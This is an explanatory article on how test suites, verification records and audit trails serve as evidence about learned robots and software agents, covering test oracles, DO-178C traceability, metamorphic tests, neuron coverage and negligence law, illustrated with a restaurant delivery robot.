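# Test suites as audit evidence for the behaviour of learned autonomous systems

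## Tests, verification records and audit trails

A test suite is a fixed collection of test cases, each with stated inputs or conditions and a way to judge the result. Engineers run test suites to find faults in software and the machines it controls. In safety-related industries, they also record the requirement each test checked, the version of the system they ran, the conditions, the method and the result. This account is called a verification record, a term that also covers records of checks by mathematical proof. Auditors, regulators, customers and accident investigators read these records, usually because they were not there when the tests ran.

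The practice grew up around programs whose rules people wrote by hand. In many robots, vehicles, aircraft functions and software agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision), a trained model now chooses some or all of the actions. Such a model is a learned policy, $a = \pi_\theta(o)$, a function $\pi$ that takes an observation $o$, say a camera image and a laser scan, and returns an action $a$. Its parameters $\theta$ may number in the millions or billions, and an optimisation procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts them until the policy scores well on data or in simulation. It is an open question how much of the old practice still works as audit evidence for systems of this kind.

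### A delivery robot that must stop for people

The running example in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, a survey of 247 papers on robot testing (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), is a small robot that carries food from a kitchen to restaurant tables. Its written requirements include that it shall not crash into people and shall not exceed 0.8 metres per second. The first is hard to test as it stands, so a developer might derive a narrower requirement: whenever a person stands less than 1.5 metres ahead, the robot shall come to a halt within one second. At top speed the robot covers at most 0.8 metres in that second, which leaves 0.7 metres to spare if the person was 1.5 metres away when the second began.

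Chur and colleagues divide a test case into four parts. The precondition is the state before the test, such as a robot driving down a straight corridor at 0.8 metres per second with its map loaded. The test input is a dummy that appears 1.2 metres ahead. The expected outcome is that the robot stops within one second. The postcondition is the state afterwards, here a stationary robot, no contact with the dummy and a log entry for the stop command. A few dozen such cases, with different distances, lighting and clothing on the dummy, make a test suite.

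The test oracle is the rule, program or person that decides whether the robot passed. For the stopping test, it can be a short script that reads the wheel speed after one second. Other oracles are harder to obtain. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain the difficulty with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. To mark "false" as the correct answer for 1900, the oracle must already have the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

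### What an auditor does with the record

An audit is a systematic, independent evaluation of evidence against set standards. Suppose a programmer wrote the robot's stopping behaviour by hand. The auditor looks up the 1.5-metre requirement in a table that links each requirement to the part of the program that implements it and to the tests that check it. Engineers call these two-way links traceability, and aviation certification relies heavily on them. NASA's *SWE-052*, an entry in its software engineering handbook, explains that tracing forward from the requirements reveals any that have no test, while tracing backward from the code reveals "orphans", pieces of the program not linked to any requirement. The project team then has to decide whether it needs them.

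For the robot, the table leads to one line of code: if the nearest person is closer than 1.5 metres, set the speed to zero. Reading that line does more than confirm that it exists. The suite may hold a test at 1.2 metres and another at 0.9 metres and none at 1.05. But the program treats every distance below 1.5 metres alike, so the two passes together with the code give good grounds to expect a stop command at 1.05 metres too. (This assumes that the sensors report the distance correctly. They need tests of their own.)

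Next the auditor reruns the test and compares the new result with the old one. This works only if the test gives the same result under the same conditions. NASA's *SWE-186* makes project managers responsible for ensuring this repeatability in unit tests, which check small separable pieces of a program. The handbook advises developers to replace the current time with a fixed date and to start random number generators from a known seed. It also lists what they should store: the version of the unit they tested, expected and actual results, execution logs, defect reports and the table that links tests to requirements. These measures and records let the auditor repeat the developer's check without having to trust the developer's summary of it.

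### The same audit with a trained network

If a learned policy replaces the hand-written rule and computes a speed from the camera image and the laser scan, the audit steps stay the same, but each becomes more complicated.

The requirement can keep its wording, but the system contains no written definition of its key word, "person". The developer conveyed the idea through example images or through a reward, which is a number the system is trained to maximise. A reward for quick deliveries with a penalty for collisions differs from a rule about 1.5 metres, so a policy can score well on the reward and still sometimes break the rule.

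An auditor who traces the requirement into the program finds a training script and a large file of numbers. In general, no single number in that file is the stopping rule. The auditor can still link the requirement to the training data and the training procedure, but this link is weaker than it looks. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the same data or procedure can yield many different models, which may differ in accuracy and robustness. The argument about 1.05 metres is also weaker. Passes at 1.2 and 0.9 metres may well make a stop at 1.05 likely, but no readable rule groups the three cases, and it is harder still to infer anything about a person in a wheelchair at 1.2 metres.

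Rerunning the test is the audit check that carries over best to learned systems. With fixed parameters, fixed input and the same hardware and software, a network will usually compute the same output, and a simulator that starts from a fixed seed can often replay a whole run. Physical trials are harder to repeat. Chur and colleagues note that sensor noise and variation in the motors make robot tests vary from run to run, while simulators misrepresent friction, sensor errors and much else. Hand-coded robots have these problems too, but with a learned policy the auditor also cannot tell from the code which small differences in the image could change the action. Agents built on language models often add further variation because they draw their output at random from a range of likely continuations.

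The auditor must also compare results. If the robot stops in 19 of 20 reruns, the auditor needs to know whether the requirement tolerates a miss, and the one pass in the developer's file doesn't show whether the robot always stops. The oracle is harder to write for software agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness in such systems as often "distributional rather than point-valued": the same query may produce different but equally acceptable responses, and what is acceptable may depend on whether a product manager or a technical lead asked. An oracle that accepts only one stored answer will reject other acceptable responses, and loosening it risks passing real failures.

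### From single records to an audit trail

A verification record covers one check. An audit trail is a broader, traceable record from which an outsider can reconstruct and check what people specified, tested and deployed, and what the system then did. The term is well established in computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an audit trail as a chronological record that allows someone to reconstruct and examine the sequence of activities around an event.

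*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made an early call for audit trails in AI. It found a lack of traceable logs covering problem definition, design, development and operation, and argued that without them developers escape accountability for later claims about their systems. It cited as a precedent the flight data recorder, which captures several types of data every second. It recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry on audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI, and that the resulting standards be free to read. It also listed the links that assessors of safety-critical software commonly expect, from system safety requirements through software requirements, architecture and design to test specifications. This list reflects conventional software and has no entry for training data or learned parameters, although the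 report mentions elsewhere that developers can already log training runs and model outputs.

Brundage and colleagues observe that assessors in safety-critical fields usually judge evidence within a larger "assurance case". An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Links and logs can supply some of that evidence, but they do not make the argument by themselves. The restaurant robot's safety case might claim that the robot is acceptably safe among diners at walking pace, and support this with narrower claims that it detects people, that it commands a stop in time and that its brakes work on a wet floor. The stopping tests bear on the claim that it commands a stop in time. Someone who reads only the test results cannot tell that the evidence on wet floors is missing.

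*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system, and of the processes behind it, to be independently evaluated against set standards. It distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about the system, and from explainability, which makes the system's decision-making understandable to people. On this definition, a robot whose network nobody can explain may still be auditable if its documentation, data history and logs are available. The European Union's AI Act imposes such duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including technical documentation and log-keeping.

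By mid-2026, the demands on audit trails for software agents had become fairly specific. An agent is auditable if authorised parties can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. Regulators and standards bodies in several jurisdictions are converging on trails that the system writes automatically, that reveal later tampering and that cover the whole chain of decisions. In practice, the developer has to log the agent's inputs, its tool calls with their parameters, its outputs and the outcomes. Fuller trails also include reasoning traces, such as plans that the agent considered and dropped. Where several agents hand work to one another, the operator of the coordinating layer has to keep the trail coherent from one agent to the next. These records help establish what an agent did, but they do not by themselves establish what it would do on another occasion.

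### The developer's care and the system's behaviour

People offer verification records as proof of two different things. One is that the developer took reasonable care, which depends on whether the people involved wrote down the hazard, chose tests that the robot could have failed, repaired what did fail and had someone else review the results. The other is that the robot will stop for the next person who walks in front of it, which depends on the robot and the restaurant.

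Whether the developer took care and whether the robot behaves safely are separate questions. A careful developer can test in every kind of light that anyone thought of and still ship a robot that drives into a waiter carrying a mirrored tray, while a careless developer can skip the tests and happen to ship a safe robot. The same entry can be useful evidence about the robot's behaviour and damaging evidence about the developer's care, for example if it shows that the robot failed 3 of 200 stopping tests and the developer shipped it anyway.

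Cen and Alur explain most clearly which evidence supports which conclusion. Records of the training procedure let an auditor run sanity checks on the developer's choices. Their example is Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. An earlier audit of the procedure might have made the company justify that weight or drop it. But an auditor typically cannot draw precise conclusions about a model's behaviour from such records. With access to the trained model, the auditor can try it on chosen inputs and see what it does, but learns nothing about the developer's process or reasoning. In much of US law, blame depends partly on intent, so access to the model alone will often not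 be enough to assign it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies adopting advanced AI systems risk having that decision later judged negligent, because the standards of care are still unsettled, and that a credible outside audit lets them document parts of reasonable care before any harm occurs. This is a sound reason to want an audit, but documenting care does not measure how often the system fails.

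### Four questions to ask of a record

Whichever of these purposes a record is meant to serve, a reader can ask whether it is authentic, whether it concerns the deployed system, whether it addresses the requirement, and how far it supports conclusions beyond the tested cases.

Authenticity means that the test took place as described and that nobody has altered or selectively deleted the results. An auditor who can't check a result directly by rerunning the test must rely on the developer to some degree. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that make this degree explicit, from the lower levels, where auditors rely on information from the company, to the highest, where they can rule out materially significant deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the upper two levels not yet feasible and placed the best current practice at the lowest.

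A genuine test record may still describe a different system from the one in use. This can happen with conventional software too, so NASA wants the version of the tested unit on file. For a learned policy, the version has to include the parameters, because retraining can change all of them without changing the surrounding program. The record also needs to cover the sensors, the settings and the software around the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit conclusions about AI systems can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds.

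Whether a test addresses the requirement depends on the test's conditions and its oracle. The dummy at 1.2 metres addresses the narrow requirement about stopping distance. It provides little evidence for "shall not crash into people", because a robot that meets the narrow requirement may still hit a child who darts out half a metre ahead. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in defence of the oracle's verdict. If the answer is a written specification, an outsider can inspect it. If the developer took the expected result from what the program did last month, a pass shows only that nothing has changed since, so any fault already present passes too. They reviewed 83 studies of oracles that language models write or act as, and in just over half of them the verdict rested on no specification.

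Claims about behaviour have the most difficulty with reach, because testing covers a finite set of cases from a range of possible inputs that is usually infinite. "The robot stopped in all 200 cases of this suite" is a suite claim, a statement only about what happened on a named suite. "The robot stops for people" is a deployment claim, a statement about how the system behaves, or how often it fails, in actual use. An authentic record of the right robot and the right requirement establishes the suite claim. The deployment claim needs a further reason to believe that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. A line of code that anyone could read supplied part of that reason for the hand-written robot, but the learned policy needs another source, such as a statistical argument about how the developer drew the test cases or a proof that covers a whole range of inputs. A runtime monitor, a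 component that checks the system while it operates, can catch some of the cases in which the inference from tested to untested cases is wrong.

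## Turning requirements into tests that an auditor can read

The restaurant robot's developer can write down what "person" should cover, which sensors must detect one and what result counts as success, even though the trained network contains no written definition of the word. An auditor can then compare the requirement with its test, however the robot turns sensor readings into motor commands.

### A vocabulary shared by buyer and developer

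Grimm, Hartzog and Smart (2017), in *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems*, attribute much of the difficulty of building reliable autonomous systems to a mismatch between human language and what sensors measure. They propose a structured exchange between the procurer, who specifies the application, and the developer, who builds the sensing and control. The method treats the algorithms as black boxes with measurable inputs and outputs, so it applies as readily to a learned policy as to hand-written code.

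The procurer first lists the nouns, verbs and modifiers that matter for the job. Nouns are things the robot must recognise or handle, verbs are actions, and modifiers are attributes such as the lighting. The procurer then writes the semantics, which are statements that combine these words, such as "confront a person after detecting one". Assumptions set the expected ranges (for instance, that "hot" means 35 degrees Celsius or more), and scenarios describe whole episodes. For each noun and verb, the developer has to disclose which sensors, actuators and algorithms the robot uses for it, and write a test.

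The worked example is a security robot that patrols a factory and raises an alarm if it finds anyone except the guard, who carries a pass. Some of its vocabulary looks like this:

| Term | What it means for the robot |
|---|---|
| Person | A person-shaped blob in the infrared camera's line of sight |
| Equipment | An obstacle at knee height in a laser scan that is not a wall |
| Security pass | A radio tag, readable within ten feet |
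| Confront | Move within three feet of the detected person and ask for the pass |
| Raise alarm | Send a wireless signal |

The table is useful before anyone runs a test, because a reader can see from it that an intruder who crouches may not make a person-shaped blob. The developer also has to list known failures, such as the trouble that the laser that finds equipment has with tall, thin objects and with bright daylight. The procurer can then narrow the assumptions, for example by keeping thin objects in containers, hanging drapes on the tables and keeping the robot out of full sunlight. Alternatively, the developer can add a vertical laser scanner. A test can also check that the robot reports light levels at which the laser will fail. Tests of single terms can allow some error, so a person detector might pass if its misses and false alarms stay within agreed bounds.

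Under its semantics, the patrol robot always patrols, confronts a person after detecting one, then checks the pass, and raises the alarm if the check fails. But after the guard has shown the pass, the robot still detects a person, so it confronts the guard again, repeatedly. The procurer has left out the verb "track", which would connect the person in view with the one the robot has already checked. Two people at once cause a similar problem. A careful reader can find both faults in the written rules, and a better person detector would not fix either.

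Further tests come from the procurer's assumptions. If the procurer expects the guard to come once an hour and turn on the lights, someone has to decide what the robot should do when the guard comes early and leaves them off. If the procurer assumes that the robot can see the whole space, a test can check that it raises an alarm when equipment blocks too much of its view.

In the intruder scenario, a single person enters, tries to steal an object and leaves. The procurer sets bounds on the entry point, the walking speed and the object's location. Success might mean detecting 80% of such intrusions. The patrol scenario limits false alarms to one in an agreed number of patrols. Grimm and colleagues expect developers to run most of these tests in simulation, which they argue is better than nothing.

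When the system fails anyway, the vocabulary helps to locate the fault. Grimm and colleagues distinguish four types of failure, which Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate with a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016:

- A syntactic failure is a failure to identify an object or action. The car's sensor system took a truck for a cloud.
- A semantic failure is a faulty translation of human intent into software, for instance of the instruction to detect everything the car might run into. The patrol robot's missing "track" belongs here.
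- A testing failure is a missing or invalid test, such as having no test with white objects lit from behind.
- A warning failure leaves users unaware of an avoidable problem, for example that the sensors cannot cope with the sun in certain positions.

One accident can involve several of these, and different people are responsible for them. A missing test is largely the developer's fault, but the procurer is partly at fault if they never mentioned the use of the system that the test would have covered.

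### From a value to limits on inputs and outputs

Some requirements start from a value such as fairness, which no sensor measures. In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) propose placing explicit limits on an opaque system's inputs and outputs. In the interpretation stage, people translate each value into norms through statements of the form "X counts as Y in context C". They then translate the norms into requirements that mention only inputs and outputs, and record which norm each requirement serves. An auditor can follow these links between a value and a check in either direction.

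One example is a system that decides on mortgages. Fairness can mean at least three things here: fairness between the bank and the customer, among customers, and over time. For fairness between the bank and the customer, the bank might adopt the norm that a loan is affordable, and that the customer should get it, if the monthly payments are below 30% of expected income. The system must then not refuse such a customer on the grounds that they can't pay. It may still lend above 30%, say to someone with a very high income. For fairness among customers, the norm might be that people in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes within \$100 of each other and loans within \$5,000, get the same decision.

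Privacy limits the inputs. Under one possible norm, customers must give the bank the information they give the tax agency and nothing more. A couple who expect a child and plan to work part-time could then keep this private, even if their income would fall to 75% of its present level.

In the observation stage, someone checks the system against the requirements by formal proof, by simulation or by monitoring it in operation. The 30% rule is easy to check because it needs only one application and one decision. The rule about similar customers needs data on many applicants, and comparing each decision with all earlier ones becomes very inefficient. Limits can also be badly chosen. A cap on the mortgage rate at 1.5 times the central bank's rate works in ordinary times but fails when that rate falls to zero, because the cap is then zero too.

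Norms this precise can also conflict. Suppose two applicants in the same age bracket want the same loan, with payments of \$1,200 a month. One earns \$4,020 a month, so the payments come to 29.9% of income and the bank must lend. The other earns \$3,980, so they come to 30.2% and the bank may refuse. But because the incomes differ by only \$40, the norm about similar customers requires the same decision for both. If the bank lends to both, the same argument applies to the next applicant, who earns slightly less, and so on. Aler Tubella and colleagues offer their figures only as illustrations, but an auditor can find this conflict by reading the norms, without access to the network. In 2019 the method was only a sketch, with no formal language for the requirements and no working implementation.

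### Tests written as sentences

In behaviour-driven development, a practice from ordinary software engineering, people write each requirement as a short scenario with a starting state (Given), an event (When) and an expected outcome (Then). A testing tool matches each sentence to a piece of code that sets up, runs or checks what the sentence describes. Nguyen, Wrede and Hochgeschwender (2025), in *Automated Behaviour-Driven Acceptance Testing of Robotic Systems*, adapted this to robots. An acceptance test checks the whole system against what its users asked for, and such tests are rare in the robotics literature: Chur and colleagues count only six papers on them. One of the tests, slightly reworded, runs:

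- Given that the cube is on the table before the pick-up starts,
- When the Panda robot arm picks up the cube and places it in bin 2,
- Then the arm does not collide with bin 2 from the start of the pick-up until the end of the placing,
- And the cube is in bin 2 after the placing ends.

Nguyen and colleagues added the phrases about time because the usual tools cannot specify when a condition should hold. In one run, the gripper slipped and pushed the cube away. The printed result listed the sentences and ended with an error that the cube was not in bin 2, followed by the cube's position and the bin's bounds. An auditor can understand this result without inspecting the controller.

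Nguyen and colleagues automated much of the work. Their software generated 14 versions of the scenario from seven objects and two bins, set up and ran each one in a simulator, and recorded which sentence failed. They repeated every version ten times for each combination of two robot arms (a Panda and a UR10), two ranges of object positions and three bin heights. Of the 840 runs per arm, 427 passed with the Panda and 329 with the UR10. Most of the UR10's failures were collisions with the bin. The built-in routine under test carries every object at a fixed height of 0.3 metres, so objects hanging from the UR10's suction cup could hit a tall bin. Neither the code comments nor the tutorial explained this setting. The Panda failed mostly because its gripper slipped, which happened more often when the objects lay close together.

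An auditor also needs to read the handwritten code behind each sentence. One sentence requires that the arm "does not collide" with the bin, but the code reports a collision only if the bin has moved more than 0.05 metres in total, so an arm that knocks it four centimetres sideways passes. The simulator also supplies exact positions. On a real robot, another component, perhaps a camera with its own recognition software, would have to establish that the cube is in the bin. The routine under test was not a learned policy. The sentences do not depend on how the controller works, but the experiment did not test how well the method works with a trained one.

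### Why such tests count as evidence of care

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took the precautions that a reasonably prudent person would have taken. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* lists the main considerations as the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the potential harm and the burden of adequate safeguards. Grimm and colleagues describe leaving out a precaution as negligent if the risk outweighs the burden of taking it. Real cases rarely have such exact figures, but suppose a vertical laser scanner costs \$500 and would remove a 1% chance of a \$200,000 injury. The expected harm is \$2,000, so it would be hard to defend leaving the scanner out.

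Foreseeability is hard to establish for learned systems because developers can often truthfully say that nobody expected the particular error. Smart and colleagues answer that developers cannot fully control how a complex robot responds to new input, but they control how much they test it and how clearly they explain its limits, and they can be at fault for those choices. On this view, tests provide "concrete evidence of due diligence". If the test data represent the robot's real surroundings well enough, the developer can claim to have anticipated the foreseeable risks. If the developer also warned clearly against use in untested surroundings, fault for an accident there shifts towards the procurer or the user. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights adds that courts often ask whether reasonable actors should have anticipated the general type of risk, even if they could not have predicted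 the exact outcome.

Like a record of failed tests, the list of the laser's known failures can become evidence against the developer. This can happen if the developer lists bright daylight as a cause of failure, then ships the robot to a sunlit hall without a test or a warning.

A passed test does not settle the case either. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported US decisions and found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, while noncompliance is rarely enough by itself. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without radio receivers missed a storm warning. The court held the owners negligent even though many tugboats had no receivers at the time, because a whole industry may lag behind in adopting available devices. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse a missing test by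 showing that competitors skip it too. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to reach the courts mainly as evidence, such as support for expert testimony, rather than as safe harbours. Software also lacks an agreed baseline. An article in Lawfare observes that a definition of "reasonable" software development has proved elusive despite long-standing efforts.

How much the tests matter also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability the maker pays even after taking all reasonable care, so proof of care is no defence. But US product law has moved away from strict liability for faulty designs. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that the influential 1998 restatement of the law weighs a design's risks against its utility, which is closer to negligence. A proposal in The ALI Adviser would change who has to bring the evidence. Someone injured by an AI system's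 behaviour could get to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the same behaviour by a human would violate important laws or norms. The developer would then probably need the test records as a defence.

### Careful tests of a bad system

None of this makes the robot safe. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge this. They want evidence that the people involved did their best, and they assume the developer wants the system to be safe. A patrol robot that exactly meets its 80% target still misses one intruder in five. When the Panda robot arm's gripper slipped, the arm could reach abnormal speeds. The test had no sentence about speed, so a run could pass anyway, and Nguyen and colleagues found top speeds well above the arm's typical 0.5 metres per second even among the runs that passed. A learned policy may also fail in a case that lies between two it passed.

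Whoever writes the tests decides what counts as a pass, and where people disagree about values, this decision can determine the result. *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, by Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, describes a self-driving car with an ambulance behind it. It assigns −1 to not giving way, −0.5 to damaging another car and −2 to hitting a person. The test oracle compares the car's action with the best one available and fails the car if the gap is too large. A car that blocks the ambulance to avoid denting another vehicle scores −1 when −0.5 was possible, so it fails. If the car could give way only by hitting a pedestrian, blocking the ambulance would be the best choice and the car would pass. But if damage to another car were scored at −1.5, the car that failed for blocking the ambulance would pass for the same action.

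Akintunde and colleagues propose a framework in which stakeholders review a selection of passed and failed tests and mark the verdicts they reject. Software then adjusts the oracle's values to fit. The process stops when the stakeholders accept the verdicts, which may well include failures. The framework does not try to settle disagreements between groups, which can end up with different oracles and use them to negotiate. For an auditor, the main gain is that the values are on record and open to challenge.

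Grimm and colleagues would take some of the choice away from the individual developer. They suggest that test and training sets could serve as standards if they were labelled with the shared vocabulary, published openly and extended whenever a new failure appeared. Standards for cribs and car seats grew in this way, with some requirements added after products failed. A developer whose system passed such a test set would have met a standard that other people helped to write, including people who had seen accidents the developer had not.

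This is a good reply for common components such as person detectors, because many companies face the same task and can pool their failures. It is weaker for the layout and habits of one factory. Unlike with a crib standard, a developer can also train the system on the published test cases, and a pass then shows little about how it handles new ones. Keeping some cases secret would help, but outsiders could then no longer read the whole test. The standards also mostly do not exist yet. Chur and colleagues report that robotics lacks unified testing processes, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

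### When nobody can write the exact answer

The oracle problem remains for tasks with many correct results. For example, a robot arm can reach for an apple along many good paths. One option is to let people judge. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) outlines a scheme in which human auditors mark each stretch of a learned robot's run as acceptable or not, and the buyer receives a sheet showing the acceptable share for each task. Bharadhwaj concedes that the full scheme, in which auditors also intervene during training, is not yet practical because nobody can watch a robot for hours or days on end.

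Software can instead check only the final state, for instance whether the robot is holding the apple. This is the usual oracle for vision-language-action models, learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It would pass a robot that knocked over a glass on the way. *MANGO* (2026) points out that it also does not distinguish between failures with different causes, and calls for automated methods that translate instructions into finer checks.

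A metamorphic test avoids the need for an exact answer by comparing two runs. The tester changes the input in a known way and states what relation should hold between the two outputs. (The mortgage norm about similar customers has this form: it does not specify whether either applicant should get the loan.) Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, run the arm once with the instruction "pick the apple" and then again with an extra object on the table, out of the way. The path should stay nearly the same:

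$$d_F\big(\tau(P, E_s),\ \tau(P, E_f)\big) \le \delta$$

Here $P$ is the instruction, $E_s$ the original scene, $E_f$ the scene with the extra object, $\tau$ the path of the gripper and $\delta$ the tolerance. If two people each walk along one of the paths, free to change speed but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance $d_F$ is the length of the shortest rope that could join them all the way. If $d_F$ is 0.15 metres, the robot fails at a tolerance of 0.1 metres and passes at 0.2 or 0.3.

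Valle and colleagues tried five such relations on five models in simulation. One of the others replaced "pick" with "grab", which should leave the robot's path unchanged, and another told the robot not to pick the apple, which should change the path. They started from 1,864 runs that had passed the final-state check and produced 9,320 pairs. At the middle tolerance, 1,991 pairs broke the relation although the second run passed the final-state check, 1,776 failed only the final-state check, and 2,519 failed both. Two experts described 192 sampled failures. Those caught only by the final-state check were mostly unfinished tasks, while the metamorphic tests more often exposed collisions, unstable movements and detours.

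An auditor should not read the percentage of pairs that broke their relation as a failure rate. It falls from 77% (7,182 pairs) at a tolerance of 0.1 metres to 25% (2,300 pairs) at 0.3 metres, but Valle and colleagues set the three tolerances at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. A tolerance at the median will fail about half of the pairs however good the robot is.

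A broken relation is only a potential fault, as Valle and colleagues note. The arm may have taken a different path that was just as safe, or its movements may vary from run to run even when nothing changes. Repeating the unchanged scene a few times would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation. A relation can also hold when the robot does the wrong thing. If the restaurant robot drives into a dummy in a red coat and then into the same dummy in a blue one, it satisfies the relation that coat colour should make no difference. At least one run in the pair therefore needs a separate check that the robot stopped.

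## Tracing requirements to a trained network

A requirement and its test can be readable even when the program being tested is not. Civil aviation has some of the strictest rules for connecting requirements, programs and tests. Its main software document is DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA publishes and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to show that airborne software meets their rules.

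The amount of evidence depends on how much harm a failure could do. The Air Current, an aviation news service, lists five development assurance levels in its glossary, from Level A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to Level E for those with no effect on safety.

### A braking rule under DO-178C

Suppose the restaurant robot's stopping rule had to meet DO-178C at Level A. The developer would write requirements at two levels of detail. The high-level requirement is that the software shall command a stop whenever a person is less than 1.5 metres ahead. Low-level requirements must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them without further information. Here there are two:

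- L1: if the measured distance is below 1.5 metres, the commanded speed shall be zero.
- L2: otherwise, the commanded speed shall equal the planned speed.

Three lines of code implement them:

```
speed = planned_speed
if distance < 1.5:
    speed = 0
```

The first line implements L2 and the other two implement L1. The developer records these links in the traceability table.

Testers derive tests from the requirements rather than from the code. If the programmer had typed 0.5 instead of 1.5, a tester working from the code would expect the robot to keep moving with a person at 1.2 metres, and the faulty program would pass. A tester working from L1 would expect a stop and find the mistake. Three tests are enough for this example. The commanded speed should be zero with a person at 1.2 or 1.49 metres, and should stay at the planned 0.8 metres per second with a person at 2.0 metres.

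A tool then measures structural coverage, the share of the program's parts that the tests exercised. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, so at least one test needs a person beyond 1.5 metres. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the robot also stopped when someone pressed its bumper, the developer could show this with three tests: one with only a person close by, one with only the bumper pressed, and one with neither.

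Coverage is useful mainly because it exposes code that no requirement explains. Say a programmer once added two lines for a trade fair and forgot about them:

```
if demo_mode:
    speed = 0.3
```

In demonstration mode, these lines override the stop, and the robot moves towards the person at 0.3 metres per second. No requirement covers the mode, so no test switches it on, and every test passes. But the coverage report shows that the last line never ran. The developer then has to add the missing test or requirement, or remove the code.

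### The same rule as a network

Now let a small network, made up for this example, compute the speed $v$ from the distance $d$:

$$h_1=\max(0,\ d-1.5),\quad h_2=\max(0,\ d-1.6),\quad h_3=\max(0,\ 1.5-d)$$

$$v=\max(0,\ 19h_1-19h_2+h_3-1.1)$$

Each $h$ is the output of a neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs and, in this kind of network, outputs zero if the sum is negative. A fourth neuron outputs the final speed. Real training would produce less tidy numbers, and usually far more of them.

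With a person at 2.0 metres, the three values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0, so $v = 9.5 - 7.6 - 1.1 = 0.8$. At 1.49 and 1.2 metres, the final sum is negative and the speed is zero. The network therefore passes all three tests. But at 0.2 metres, $h_3$ is 1.3 and $v$ is 0.2, so the robot drives into the person. It does this at every distance below 0.4 metres, perhaps because nobody stood that close in the training data.

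| Link | Hand-written rule | Network |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirement to test | Present | Present |
| High-level to low-level requirements | L1 and L2 | Missing, because training replaces this step |
| Low-level requirement to code | L1 to two lines, L2 to one | Missing |
| Code back to requirement | Each line has a stated purpose | The code as a whole runs the network, but no single weight has a stated purpose |
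| Structural coverage | Exposes the trade-fair lines | Reaches 100% and misses the fault |

The aviation industry has acknowledged these gaps. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by SAE International and EUROCAE for an FAA meeting, states that the low-level design a machine develops is "not directly traceable to functional needs". Cofer (2023) writes in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the layers, neurons, weights and individual lines of code do not represent design choices traceable to specific requirements.

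A problem with structural coverage is that a single test case can yield 100%, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point this out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a September 2025 conference paper. The program that runs a network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the input. For the small network above, the test at 2.0 metres executes every line. Even if the programmer wrote the maximum as a decision, that one test would exercise both branches, since $h_1$ is positive and $h_3$ is zero.

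One test at 1.2 metres executes all three lines of the hand-written rule, just as one test executes all of the network's code. If someone adds lines to the rule that no requirement explains, the coverage figure drops. In a network, however, unwanted behaviour comes from the values of the weights, and coverage stays at 100% whatever those values are.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed a substitute that looks at the neurons' outputs. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

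$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ f(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $T$ is the test suite, $N$ the set of neurons, $f(n,x)$ the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, and $t$ a threshold that the tester chooses. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage.

In the small network with $t = 0$, the test at 1.2 metres activates the third neuron, and the test at 2.0 metres activates the first two and the output neuron. Neuron coverage is then 100%, but the fault below 0.4 metres remains. A network can activate neurons that the tests have already activated, but more strongly or in new combinations, and produce a wrong result.

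Early results differed on how hard it was to reach full neuron coverage. *DeepXplore* found that all 10,000 test images in a standard set of handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reported that 25 random inputs could bring coverage close to 100%, but that this still left wrong behaviour in unusual cases undetected. These figures depend heavily on the network and on the threshold for counting a neuron as covered.

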